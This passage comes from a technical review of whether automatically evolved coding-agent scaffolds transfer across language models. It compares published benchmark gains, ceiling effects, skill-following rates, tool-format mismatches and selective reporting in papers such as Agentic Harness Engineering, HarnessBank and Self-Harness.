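One passage in the appendix gives the Mendel scaffold's score on Qwen as 61.7%. Three tables give 78.3%, so the lower figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. If it were correct, the evolved agent would have scored below its seed.

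The paper's most striking transfer score comes from Polyglot. A scaffold that evolved on a subset of the benchmark with Qwen solved 210 of all 225 tasks (93.3%) on Qwen and 218 (96.9%) on V4-Pro, so the stronger model added eight tasks. The paper doesn't compare the V4-Pro score with the seed agent's score on the same model, which would show how much the scaffold contributed. On Qwen the seed agent solved only 50.8% of the subset, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot tests, a better model alone raised that system's seed score as much as the entire run had.

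### Agentic Harness Engineering: one scaffold, five new settings

The system in *Agentic Harness Engineering* edits a scaffold's prompt, tools, memory and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps). In ten rounds and about 32 hours, it raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% with GPT-5.4 at the "high" reasoning setting. The experimenters then ran the seed and evolved scaffolds on three models from other companies and on GPT-5.4 at the "medium" and "xhigh" settings.

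Scores rose in all five transfer tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen 3.6 Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 points at each of the two other settings. The three outside models gained 7.2 points on average, close to the 7.3 points gained by the model used in the run.

DeepSeek gained more points than the run's model, but its failures fell by slightly less, 21% against 24%. Qwen's failures fell by 14% and Gemini's by 8%. Which scale is better is debatable, but the paper's statement that models "further from saturation" gain more doesn't hold among DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini, since Gemini had the lowest seed score and the smallest gain.

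The weak-seed explanation doesn't fit this system as well as it fits the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. The seed agent had only a shell, but with GPT-5.4 it came within about two points of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which scored 71.9%. The evolved agent beat Codex by about five points. The experimenters didn't test any human-made scaffolds with the other models, so nobody knows whether the evolved agent would beat them there too.

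Two design choices make this test cleaner than the earlier ones. The editing agent can't change the model settings, so it can't raise its score by switching to a stronger model or a larger reasoning budget. Its instructions also require every component that calls a language model to read the model's name from a shared setting, so changing that setting should replace the model everywhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine's winning SWE-bench agent, by contrast, had a tie-breaking function that may have kept its own model.

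The paper's list of settings shows that GPT-5.4 ran at "xhigh" as the editing agent and at "high" as the solving agent, so the "xhigh" setting was not entirely new to the scaffold. As with Claude on Polyglot in the Darwin Gödel Machine's test, the setting that wrote the edits gained little from them when solving the tasks.

The paper claims more about what transferred than its scores support. It reports that the new memory, tools and middleware each helped when the experimenters added them to the seed agent separately, while the new prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points. From this it infers that factual structure transfers across tasks and models but written strategy does not. But the experimenters tested these separate additions on Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark used in the run, and the paper doesn't test them with the other models, so the results show which parts helped in the original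 setting. To find out which parts transfer, the experimenters would have to repeat the additions on other models, such as DeepSeek and Gemini.

### When the time limit is part of the fit

The evolved scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score by 7.3 points at "high" reasoning, but by only 2.3 points with either less or more reasoning. The experimenters limited each task to one hour and counted timeouts as failures.

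Their explanation is that the run had fitted the scaffold's step budget and time limit to GPT-5.4 at "high". At "medium" the model has more time for each step but reasons less well. At "xhigh" it reasons longer, so more attempts hit the time limit. In the limitations section, they say the transfer scores therefore reflect both how portable the scaffold is and how closely it fits the conditions of the run.

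The evolved scaffold's additions make this plausible. One piece of middleware forces a final check before the agent can finish, and the paper found that it increased the number of steps on hard tasks. Even at "high", the full evolved scaffold solved only 53.3% of the hard tasks. The seed agent with only the new memory added solved 63.3%. The paper attributes this to repeated checks using up the budget on long tasks, and a slower setting would make each check use more of that budget.

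The evidence is still thin. The gain at "high" differs from the other two by 5 points, or fewer than five of the 89 tasks, so chance could explain the gap. Counting the attempts that timed out in each cell would be a direct test. The experimenters must have identified those attempts, because they excluded them from average token use.

The same problem could affect comparisons between companies. An agent can take fewer steps in an hour with a slow provider than with a fast one, and a provider's response time can vary from day to day. Some of the difference between DeepSeek's gain and Gemini's may therefore come from speed. A longer limit in the transfer test would help, but the edits would still be those selected under the one-hour limit. The paper suggests repeating the whole run under several settings.

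Wang and colleagues raised the time limit from one hour to five before the larger Huxley-Gödel experiment, so that the search would be less likely to discard strong agents for being slow.

### HarnessCompass and scaffolds that change during a task

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a shell-only seed agent and GPT-5.4. In five rounds, the system raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 54% to 66%. The abstract says that the evolved scaffold also "transfers effectively to held-out tasks and other models", but gives no figures for either.

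To avoid overfitting to the tasks, their method rejects any edit that names a particular task, test function or private symbol, and any code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. It has no equivalent rule for models, so an edit that compensates for a behavior found only in GPT-5.4 would pass as long as its wording was general.

Another part of the method could fit the scaffold even more closely to one model. After a failed task, the system asks the solving model where the scaffold got in its way and what was missing, once before revealing the result and once after. It keeps only complaints that the record of the attempt supports. This gives the editing model better evidence, but all of it is about one model's difficulties. Collecting such reports from two or three models and acting on the shared complaints would be an easy variation to test.

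Both this paper and *Agentic Harness Engineering* argue in their introductions that the best scaffold differs from model to model, and give this as a reason to automate adapting it. This is consistent with their claims of transfer, because a scaffold can beat the seed agent on a new model and still do worse than one evolved on that model. The Huxley, Mendel and Agentic Harness Engineering tests don't include a fresh evolution run on the new model, so they can't show whether the transferred scaffold does worse.

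Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent as starting with a shell and extending its own scaffold while it solves a task. Running it on two models compares how well each model builds a scaffold for itself. To test transfer, researchers would have to save the scaffold one model built and give it, unchanged, to another.

### Weak and negative transfers

In every complete test on a new model in these papers, the evolved scaffold scored at least as high as its seed. Some evolved scaffolds did score below their seeds when the experimenters kept the same model and changed the tasks.

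*Mendel Gödel Machine* tested scaffolds evolved on Polyglot on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual, still using Qwen. On SWE-bench Pro, the seed agent solved 10 tasks, the Huxley scaffold 8 and the Mendel scaffold 16. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they solved 25, 26 and 33, respectively. The Huxley scaffold had gained 27 points on Polyglot, but almost none of that gain carried over to the new tasks.

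*Agentic Harness Engineering* tested scaffolds evolved on Terminal-Bench 2 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4. The seed agent solved 376. Two competing methods, which mostly add written advice to the prompt, solved 373 and 371. The paper's own scaffold solved 378, two more than the seed agent, which the abstract accurately describes as the "highest aggregate success". The evolved agent also used 12% fewer tokens than the seed agent, which is probably the more useful result.

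The evolved scaffold gained 0.4 points on new tasks with a model used in the run, and 5.1 to 10.1 points on the run's tasks with new models from other companies. This suggests that the run fitted the scaffold more closely to Terminal-Bench 2 than to GPT-5.4. A cross-model test can't detect a close fit to the run's tasks if it reuses them, as all the cross-model tests with complete scores in this section do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's test with GPT-5 changed both the model and the tasks, but it is the only one without a seed score.

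### The scores side by side

The table lists the cross-model results, with the model from each run first. "Not given" marks a score missing from the published comparison, and "gain only" marks a gain reported without the two scores behind it.

| Scaffold and tasks | Model | Seed | Evolved | Gain | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley, 207 unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks | GPT-5 mini (run) | 34.8% | 40.1% | 5.3 | 1 |
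| | GPT-5 | not given | 48.8% | unknown | 1 |
| Huxley, SWE-bench-Live Lite | GPT-5.1 Codex mini | not given | 27.0% | unknown | not given |
| Huxley method rerun, 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (run) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 5.0 | 1 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 1 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 25.0 | 1 |
| Mendel, same 60 tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (run) | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 | 1 |
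| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% | 30.0 | 1 |
| Mendel, 225 Polyglot tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (run) | not given | 93.3% | unknown | 1 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | not given | 96.9% | unknown | 1 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering, 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks | GPT-5.4 high (run) | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 | 2 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 | probably 2 |
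| | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 | probably 2 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 | probably 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 medium | gain only | gain only | 2.3 | probably 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 xhigh | gain only | gain only | 2.3 | probably 2 |

The last column is largely inferred from the scores. The Huxley and Mendel percentages match whole numbers of tasks, which suggests one attempt per task. The improvement run in Agentic Harness Engineering made two attempts at each task. Gemini's 36.5% would be 32.5 tasks out of 89, so the experimenters must have averaged several attempts there too.

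### Direction and size

These papers and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper contain 13 cross-model tests for which the gain over the seed agent is known, four of them from the Darwin Gödel Machine. All 13 gains are positive, ranging from 1.2 to 40.5 points.

The gain on the model used in the run poorly predicts the gain on a new model. The new model gained more in six tests and less in seven. Its gain ranged from less than a tenth of the run model's, for the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent on the Claude models, to five times the run model's, for the Huxley scaffold on V4-Pro.

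The seed scores are a slightly better guide to which model gains more. In all six tests where the new model gained more than the run's model, it had scored lower in the seed scaffold. In the three tests where the new model is known to have scored higher in the seed scaffold, it gained less. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini are exceptions, since both started well below GPT-5.4 and gained less.

Part of this pattern may arise because the gain is calculated from the seed score. A seed agent that happens to do badly on a new model has both a low starting point and a large gain, so noisy seed scores would make low-scoring models seem to gain more even if a scaffold helped every model equally. Running the seed agent twice, and using the first score as the starting point and the second to calculate the gain, would remove this effect.

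The 13 tests are also not fully independent, because they involve only five evolved scaffolds, and the six tests outside Polyglot and Terminal-Bench 2 all use tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The Huxley and Mendel scaffolds also have the same seed scores. None of the papers tests transfer for several agents from repeated runs of the same method, so it is unclear how much the transfer results depend on which agent a run happens to return.

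### How selective reporting could produce the pattern

Gains in every reported test could arise because evolved scaffolds usually help or because teams publish only the tests that went well. There is no evidence that any of these teams hid a bad result, but a small amount of selection could have a large effect on the reported results.

A team that publishes only its best results can report gains from a scaffold that makes no difference on any new model. If the team tested such a scaffold on four models with 60 tasks each, each gain would have a standard error of about 9 points, and the two best gains would be about 9 and 3 points on average. Nine of the 13 gains are about 10 points or less and come from tests with 225 tasks or fewer, so this kind of selection could account for many of them. Selection can't easily account for the gains of 25 and 30 points on V4-Pro or 40.5 points on Claude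 3.7 Sonnet, which are all about three standard errors or more.

Selective emphasis in the papers is easier to see. The abstract of *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports gains of 5.1 to 10.1 points on three other model families but gives the two gains of 2.3 points only in the body of the paper. The introduction to *Mendel Gödel Machine* illustrates transfer with the 96.9% score on Polyglot, which has no seed score for comparison, rather than the SWE-bench test, which has one. That paper also reports relative improvements, which look larger for models with low seed scores. The rise from 45% to 75% on V4-Pro is reported as a 66.7% improvement, compared with 14.6% on Qwen.

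In the tests that changed the tasks, only competing methods lost tasks overall. The Huxley scaffold lost two on SWE-bench Pro in the Mendel paper, and the two prompt-based methods lost three and five on SWE-bench Verified in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. The new methods may be better, but a team usually develops its own method until it works and runs the baselines once, and a method that failed to transfer might never have been published.

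Teams could rule out most of this by naming the test models before the improvement run ends and publishing every result. Transferring the second- and third-best agents from the same run would also show whether the published agent was typical.

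## Why the same scaffold helps one model more than another

Published gains from the same scaffold differ widely between models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench scaffold added 10 points with o3-mini and 40.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A strong model may have few failures left for a scaffold to fix, and a weak one may not use the scaffold's features. The scaffold may also correct a fault that the new model doesn't have.

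### Six models and what they gained

Lin and colleagues measured how much each of six models gains when a scaffold evolves around it. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, then a modifying model reads the attempts, the scores and the grader's feedback and edits the scaffold for the next batch. Each task counts once, with the score the agent got before the modifying model saw that task, so an edit can't raise the score on the tasks that prompted it. The reported gain averages over all versions of the scaffold, including the original one used for the first batch, so the finished scaffold would probably show a larger gain.

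On SWE-bench Verified, the modifying model could change only the agent's *skills*, which are written procedures in separate files that the agent loads into its context when needed. The tools and control code stayed the same.

Each of the six models went through this process three times, once each with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B as the modifying model. Lin and colleagues define a model's benefit as the largest of its three gains. The averages and the shares of failures in this table are calculated from their SWE-bench scores.

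| Solving model | Score with original scaffold | Gains with edits by Opus, Sonnet, Qwen3-235B | Benefit (largest gain) | Average gain | Share of failures removed, at the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4, 4.0, 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 17.3, 17.1, 19.3 | 19.3 | 17.9 | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 11.0, 11.4, 15.8 | 15.8 | 12.7 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | −1.0, 2.4, −0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 7% |
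| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8, 2.4, 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.2, 2.6, 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 10% |

The upward bias from picking the largest gain has a large effect on Haiku 4.5's result. Its benefit of 2.4 points comes from the run with Sonnet's edits. It scored below its starting point with edits by Opus or Qwen3-235B, and its average gain across the three runs was only 0.3 points. The bias can't explain the large gains of Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, since each of their runs added at least 11 points.

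The choice of modifying model mattered much less. Average gains from the best and worst of the seven models differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark.

### How much does a ceiling explain?

The models in the middle of the table gained the most, while the weakest and strongest gained little. Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a ceiling effect.

Qwen3-235B gained over seven times as many points as Opus, but the share of its failures that it removed was only about 2.4 times as large. If Opus had also removed 24% of its failures, it would have gained 6.3 points instead of 2.6. By this measure, Opus's lower starting failure rate accounts for 13 of the 16.7 points between the two gains, and something else accounts for the other 3.7.

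On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tasks that require calls to real online tools, GPT-OSS-120B gained the most, 7.0 points from a base of 28.0%, while Opus gained 3.6 points from 61.0%. Nearly all of that difference comes from Opus having fewer failures left to fix, since failures fell by 9% to 10% for both models. They fell by 1% for Qwen3-32B, the weakest model.

The SWE-bench result is different in log-odds, which have no ceiling. Qwen3-235B gained 0.94 on that scale and Opus gained 0.14, almost the same ratio as in points. The right scale depends on whether a quarter of the failures is equally hard to remove for both models. It probably isn't, because the tasks that Opus still fails are presumably among the hardest in the set.

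The strong models' gains are also close in size to the noise. On 500 tasks, with scores at this level, the difference between two separate scores has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Opus scored above its baseline with all seven modifying models, but those gains aren't independent because they are all measured against the same baseline score.

A ceiling effect is a poor explanation for Haiku 4.5's near-zero average gain, since the model failed a third of the tasks. The Claude models on the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot test also had many failures left to fix. A strong model can still gain when a scaffold supplies a step that the model tends to miss. In one task from SkillsBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks in 11 fields, Opus had to process a stream of job records and scored 0.67 because it left out a filter. With a skill that named the filter, it scored 1.0.

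### Skills that weak models don't load or don't follow

Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve on SWE-bench but gained little. Lin and colleagues looked for the cause on SkillsBench, where each agent started with no skills and could use only those the modifying model wrote along the way.

They counted how often each model loaded at least one skill. For those attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the skill into a checklist of instructions and judged the record of the attempt against it, with the solving model's name removed. The table's "loaded and followed" column is the product of the two rates before it.

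| Model | Loaded a skill | Followed it, once loaded | Loaded and followed | Passed, once loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.6% | 44.2% | 19.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 60.0% | 47.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.7% | 75.7% | 72.4% | 17.7% |

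Qwen3-32B loaded a skill and followed it in about one in 28 attempts, compared with almost three in four for Opus, so even very good skills could hardly have helped Qwen.

One of Qwen3-32B's failures to load a skill was caused by formatting. On a 3D-graphics task, the model picked the right skill but put the loading command in the same message as its analysis and plan. The environment accepts only one command at a time, so it rejected the message, and the model continued without the skill. A scaffold with looser format rules could have accepted the command.

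When asked to turn an essay into an audiobook, Qwen3-32B did load the skill, which listed several text-to-speech methods to try in turn. The first failed because a file was missing. The model never tried the others and declared the task complete without a valid output.

Weak models also follow a skill less closely as they work. The judge scored each attempt from 0 to 1 at different stages on how closely it followed the skill.

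| Stage of the attempt | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after loading | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Midway | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Final turn | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The pattern this diagnosis is meant to explain doesn't appear on SkillsBench. Qwen3-32B gained 5.8 points there, the same as Opus. Qwen3-235B gained only 1.1 points, or one task, though it gained more than any other model on SWE-bench. The load and following rates therefore can't be assumed to hold on SWE-bench. Measuring them in the SWE-bench runs would be a more direct test.

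The measured rates of skill-following may also be too high for strong models. Opus might have taken many of the steps in a skill without reading it, and the judge would still have marked it as following the skill. The judge was Sonnet, which was grading itself and two closely related models, though it couldn't see their names.

Both failures involve text that the model must retrieve and then follow. Some scaffold changes require neither step. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine automatically retries after an empty patch. Weak models may benefit more from such changes, but this is untested here because the modifying models could not edit the control code.

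### Patches that fit a model's main failure

Whether a scaffold change helps also depends on what goes wrong without it. *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) evolved scaffolds for Qwen3.6-27B, using Claude Opus 4.8 to diagnose the failures and write the edits. It sorts the scaffolds into a grid by the part each edit changes (prompt, stored knowledge, running code or settings) and the kind of failure it targets, and keeps only the best scaffold in each cell. This approach, known as quality-diversity search, keeps good solutions to several different problems, which later rounds can combine.

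A candidate has to pass four checks before it gets a full evaluation:

1. The test ran without infrastructure faults, such as a crashed sandbox.
2. The new part of the scaffold actually ran at least once, which a logged signal confirms.
3. The gain over the parent on the same tasks is at least 1.96 standard errors.
4. The candidate beats its parent.

On unseen tasks from seven benchmarks, the evolved scaffolds beat the originals by 5.1 to 15.4 points. All the gains except the smallest, on 26 SWE-bench tasks, are statistically significant.

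In four of the domains, the most common failure was what Luo and colleagues call "thinking runaway", in which the model keeps reasoning until it uses up its token allowance and then returns an empty answer. The successful patch switches reasoning off only after this happens. On LiveCode, a programming benchmark, neither 16 times the token allowance nor switching reasoning off throughout gave the same gain.

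Luo and colleagues then tried the patches on a larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They also ran the search from scratch for the new models, which provides a baseline that most transfer tests lack.

| Benchmark | New model | Its main failure | Gain from the 27B model's patch | Gain from a patch for its own failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated phone apps) | Qwen, 397B | careless errors | 0.2 | 13.6 |
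| AppWorld | Gemini 3 Flash | careless errors | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| Omni-MATH (competition maths) | Qwen, 397B | runaway reasoning, like the 27B model | 11.0 | same patch |
| Omni-MATH | Gemini 3 Flash | too little reasoning | −1.5 | 15.3 |

On AppWorld, the 27B model tends to stall with empty turns, and its patch makes the agent verify its work before it finishes. The other two models finish but make careless mistakes. A checklist before submission helped them but added only 1.2 points on the 27B model. On Omni-MATH, the two Qwen models share a problem, and the 27B model's patch added 11.7 points on that model and almost as much on the larger one.

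Scaffolds transferred almost completely between the same two models, both from one company, on one benchmark and not at all on another. This is hard to reconcile with any rule that scaffolds transfer within a model family. The checklist worked equally well on a Qwen model and a Google model because both made the mistakes it catches.

A change that helps one model can do real harm to another. Raising the amount of reasoning helped Gemini, but when Luo and colleagues added the same change to the 397B model's evolved scaffold, its score fell by 15.7 points. Gemini lost only 1.5 points with the Qwen patch. The recovery step never ran because Gemini doesn't overrun its allowance, so the loss must come from noise or from other parts of the scaffold.

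Luo and colleagues conclude that the scaffold doesn't transfer between models, but that the procedure of diagnosing failures, searching for patches and verifying them does. Their results support this for three solving models on two benchmarks. But they varied the solving model and used Opus 4.8 to diagnose failures, so the procedure might work less well if a weaker model did the diagnosis.

Gemini's 15.3-point gain should also be counted separately, because it came from turning up the model's reasoning, which uses more computation per task. The editing agent in *Agentic Harness Engineering* is not allowed to change that setting, and a reader who counts only better tools and procedures as self-improvement would exclude the gain.

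### Different models accept different edits

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had each model edit its own scaffold. MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5 started from the same kind of minimal scaffold, with a short prompt, file tools and a shell. In each round, the system grouped failed attempts by cause, and the model proposed several small edits. The system accepted an edit only if it raised the score on one of two sets of tasks and didn't lower it on the other. The model saw its attempts on only one of the sets.

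| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (64 tasks) | 42.2% to 53.9% | 18.0% to 36.7% | 46.1% to 57.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | 46.0% to 52.5% | 19.5% to 41.5% | 52.0% to 55.5% |
| AppWorld (180 tasks) | 48.6% to 58.9% | 22.5% to 52.2% | 44.4% to 85.0% |

The scores rose on both sets of tasks in all nine cases, but the acceptance rule made that nearly inevitable. Edits were kept based partly on their hidden-set scores, so those scores are biased upwards, like those of any selected agent.

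On Terminal-Bench, the accepted edits followed each model's habits:

- MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore without producing the required file. Its new scaffold tells it to create a first version early and interrupts it after 50 tool calls. Another edit corrects the label it uses for images.
- Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repeated failed commands and sometimes deleted its own work. In one task, it wrote the required script, failed to edit it several times, removed it and stopped. Its scaffold now bans exact repeats and, after a tool error, tells it to create any missing file.
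- GLM-5 installed programs in ways that did not last from one shell command to the next. Its scaffold explains how to make the changes permanent.

On the other benchmarks, the three models ended up with more similar edits. All the SWE-bench scaffolds gained a stricter check before submission. MiniMax's scaffold has separate checks for an empty patch and for failing tests, Qwen's passes the patch to a helper agent, and GLM-5's installs missing packages and reruns the test. On AppWorld, all three scaffolds now tell the agent to read every page of a list of results. Before that, GLM-5 had updated payment records after reading only the first page.

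Similar edits still brought very different gains on AppWorld, 10.3 points for MiniMax and 40.6 for GLM-5. GLM-5 had also been giving written answers to tasks that asked only for an action, which AppWorld's grader can count as a failure. A single rule against this may have turned many otherwise completed tasks into passes, though the published scores don't separate that rule's effect from the effects of the others.

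Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compare each model only with itself. They don't show how MiniMax's edits would affect GLM-5, so the claim that each model needs its own scaffold is an inference from the list of edits. A second run with the same model might also have produced a different list. The HarnessBank results are stronger evidence because each patch was also run on a model with a different main failure.

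### Tool formats that models learned in training

Companies now train their models to code with a particular set of tools, so a scaffold that offers different tools can make a good model look worse. The coding editor Cursor (2025) gives each model its own instructions and tools because models may favour patterns that resemble what they saw in training.

OpenAI's Codex models, for example, train with few tools and learn to search, read and edit through the shell. Cursor wanted them to use its own tools, so it gave the tools names closer to those of shell commands and told the models to prefer them. Listing a tool that reports code-style errors wasn't enough to get Codex to use it, so Cursor also spelled out when to call it.

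Cursor also told Codex not to waste tokens, and the model sometimes abandoned ambitious tasks as not worth the tokens. An improvement run could easily accept an instruction like that if its model took it less literally.

Cursor also tested a scaffold that discards the model's earlier reasoning between steps. GPT-5-Codex's performance dropped 30% on Cursor's internal benchmark, while OpenAI had reported a drop of only 3% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench. The benchmarks differ, so the two figures don't isolate how much the effect depends on the model, but the gap is large for two closely related models.

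The formats clash most visibly in file editing. In one common format, the model quotes the exact text to replace and then gives the new text. OpenAI's models learn to write a patch instead, which lists the lines to remove and add. *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (2026) reports that the performance of OpenCode, which used text replacement, dropped noticeably with GPT-5 models. OpenCode's developers added a patch tool for GPT models and kept the old tools for Claude and others. Warp, a coding terminal, reported a 3–5% improvement after adapting its own scaffold to Codex models.

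The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent gained a text-replacement editor during its run with Claude. The editor may partly explain why the agent helped another Claude model so much more than o3-mini, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not test the editor on its own with either model.

A newer model can also work less well with a scaffold than older ones from the same company. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes invent extra fields when they call the edit tool of Pi, a third-party coding agent. Pi rejects these calls, although the edit text was correct in every case he inspected. Older Claude models don't make this mistake.

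The failure appeared only in long sessions. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate. A strict mode, which stops the model from writing fields that the tool doesn't define, eliminated the failure.

Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic trains its newer models in an environment like Claude Code, its own coding agent. Claude Code silently drops unknown fields, so a model that adds them would still complete its task and receive its reward. Pi's edit tool also nests its arguments in a list, while Claude Code's is flat. Anthropic's training methods aren't public. Ronacher did observe the rejected calls, though in a small number of sessions.

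If he is right, a transfer test from an older Claude model to a newer one could show a smaller gain for a reason unrelated to the evolved tool's quality. Counting rejected tool calls in each of the four cells would show whether this happened.

### Parts that a stronger model makes unnecessary

Developers also remove parts of a scaffold when a better model arrives. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes scaffolds as full of assumptions about what the model can't do alone, which become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that clear the context during a long job.

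Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes Anthropic's work on having Claude build whole applications without human help. According to *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a commentary on that post, the scaffold shrank with each model:

- With Sonnet 4.5, the context resets were essential.
- Opus 4.5 had the problem to a lesser degree, so the engineers let it work in one continuous session and had the scaffold condense the history automatically.
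- With Opus 4.6, they also dropped the part that divided the work into sprints, and long builds stayed coherent.

Two Anthropic engineers also concluded, in a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), that the scaffold has to change as the models improve.

An improvement run on Sonnet 4.5 might well have discovered context resets and made a real gain with them. On Opus 4.6, the same resets would probably add little and could even lower the score under a tight time limit, as the extra checks may have done in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. The size of the effect is unknown because Anthropic's accounts explain design decisions but don't give scores with and without each part.

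Some parts of a scaffold still help stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold than its predecessor did. A tool that can edit one line of a long file saves work for any model, but a reset compensates for a particular weakness that a better model may not have.

### Which changes are likely to carry over

The table orders common scaffold changes roughly from most to least likely to help a new model. Much of the order is inferred, because researchers rarely move a single change from one model to another.

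| Type of change | Example | Where it is likely to help | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an obstacle in the task itself | reading every page of a list | most models, but less if they already do it | Inferred. Three models in *Self-Harness* arrived at this edit separately. |
| Fixing a failure that several models share | a checklist before submission | models that make the same mistake on the same kind of task | Measured by Luo and colleagues, on two benchmarks |
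| Written advice that the model must load | skills | models that load skills and follow them | Lin and colleagues measured loading and following. The effect on transfer is inferred. |
| A particular tool format | text replacement or patches | models trained on a similar format, which may exclude newer ones from the same company | Developers' reports, with some error rates and few scores |
| A workaround for a model's weakness | context resets | models with that weakness, so often not the next version | Developers' reports without scores |
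| Limits on reasoning, steps or time | more reasoning per task | hard to predict, and possibly harmful | Measured by Luo and colleagues, with a loss of 15.7 points in the worst case |

Advice about particular tasks doesn't fit into this order. *HarnessCompass* (2026) shows that an improvement run can store very specific advice when nothing screens its edits, such as a note to patch one named function if one particular sum fails. That note would help almost any model that meets the same task again, but none that meets a different one. The screened run instead stored principles, such as tracing a wrong value back to the function that produces it and fixing it there, along with the conditions for using them. The paper tested the finished scaffold on Claude Sonnet 4.6 after evolving it with GPT-5.4, but only as a whole, so the test can't show which of its parts helped.

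Testing the changes one at a time on each model would check the order in the table. For the Darwin Gödel Machine's six published edits, this would require testing eight versions per model, counting the seed agent and the finished one. One pass over the 200 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about $1,200, so the eight versions would cost over $9,000 for that model alone. That may be why nobody has published such a test.

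Logging how often each part of the scaffold runs takes far less compute, since it needs no extra attempts. Luo and colleagues already do this to remove patches that never run. In a transfer test, the same log would record which parts ran on the new model, and a part that never ran there can't have raised or lowered the score.

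## Comparing improvement runs made with different base models

In 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 20.0% to 50.0%. In 2026 *Mendel Gödel Machine* reported a seed agent that solved 68.3% of 60 of those tasks before any self-improvement, 18 points more than the best agent of the 2025 run. Self-improvement then added 10 points, a third of the 2025 gain. The 2025 agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and the 2026 agents on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so these figures don't show that the newer seed scaffold was excellent or that the newer method was weak.

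### Higher seeds and lower ceilings

The Darwin Gödel Machine's seed agent scored between 19.0% and 23.0% on SWE-bench with three models from late 2024 and early 2025. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Wang and colleagues ran nearly the same seed agent on GPT-5 mini, and it solved 40.0% of 60 tasks. Their runs could therefore improve by at most 60 percentage points, compared with about 80 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

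If a method always removed the same share of failures, it would gain fewer points with a better base model. The Darwin run gained 30 points by removing 37.5% of its seed agent's failures. Removing the same share would add 22.5 points for an agent that starts at 40.0%, but only 11.9 points for one that starts at 68.3%. By this measure, the Mendel run's 10-point gain, a 32% reduction in failures, is almost as good as the Darwin run's.

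The highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified is probably below 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create the benchmark, published an audit concluding that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark and a report in The Decoder, the audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, have tests that reject correct solutions. An agent may still pass some of these by happening to write what the tests expect, but one that works only from the bug report would struggle to score far above 84%.

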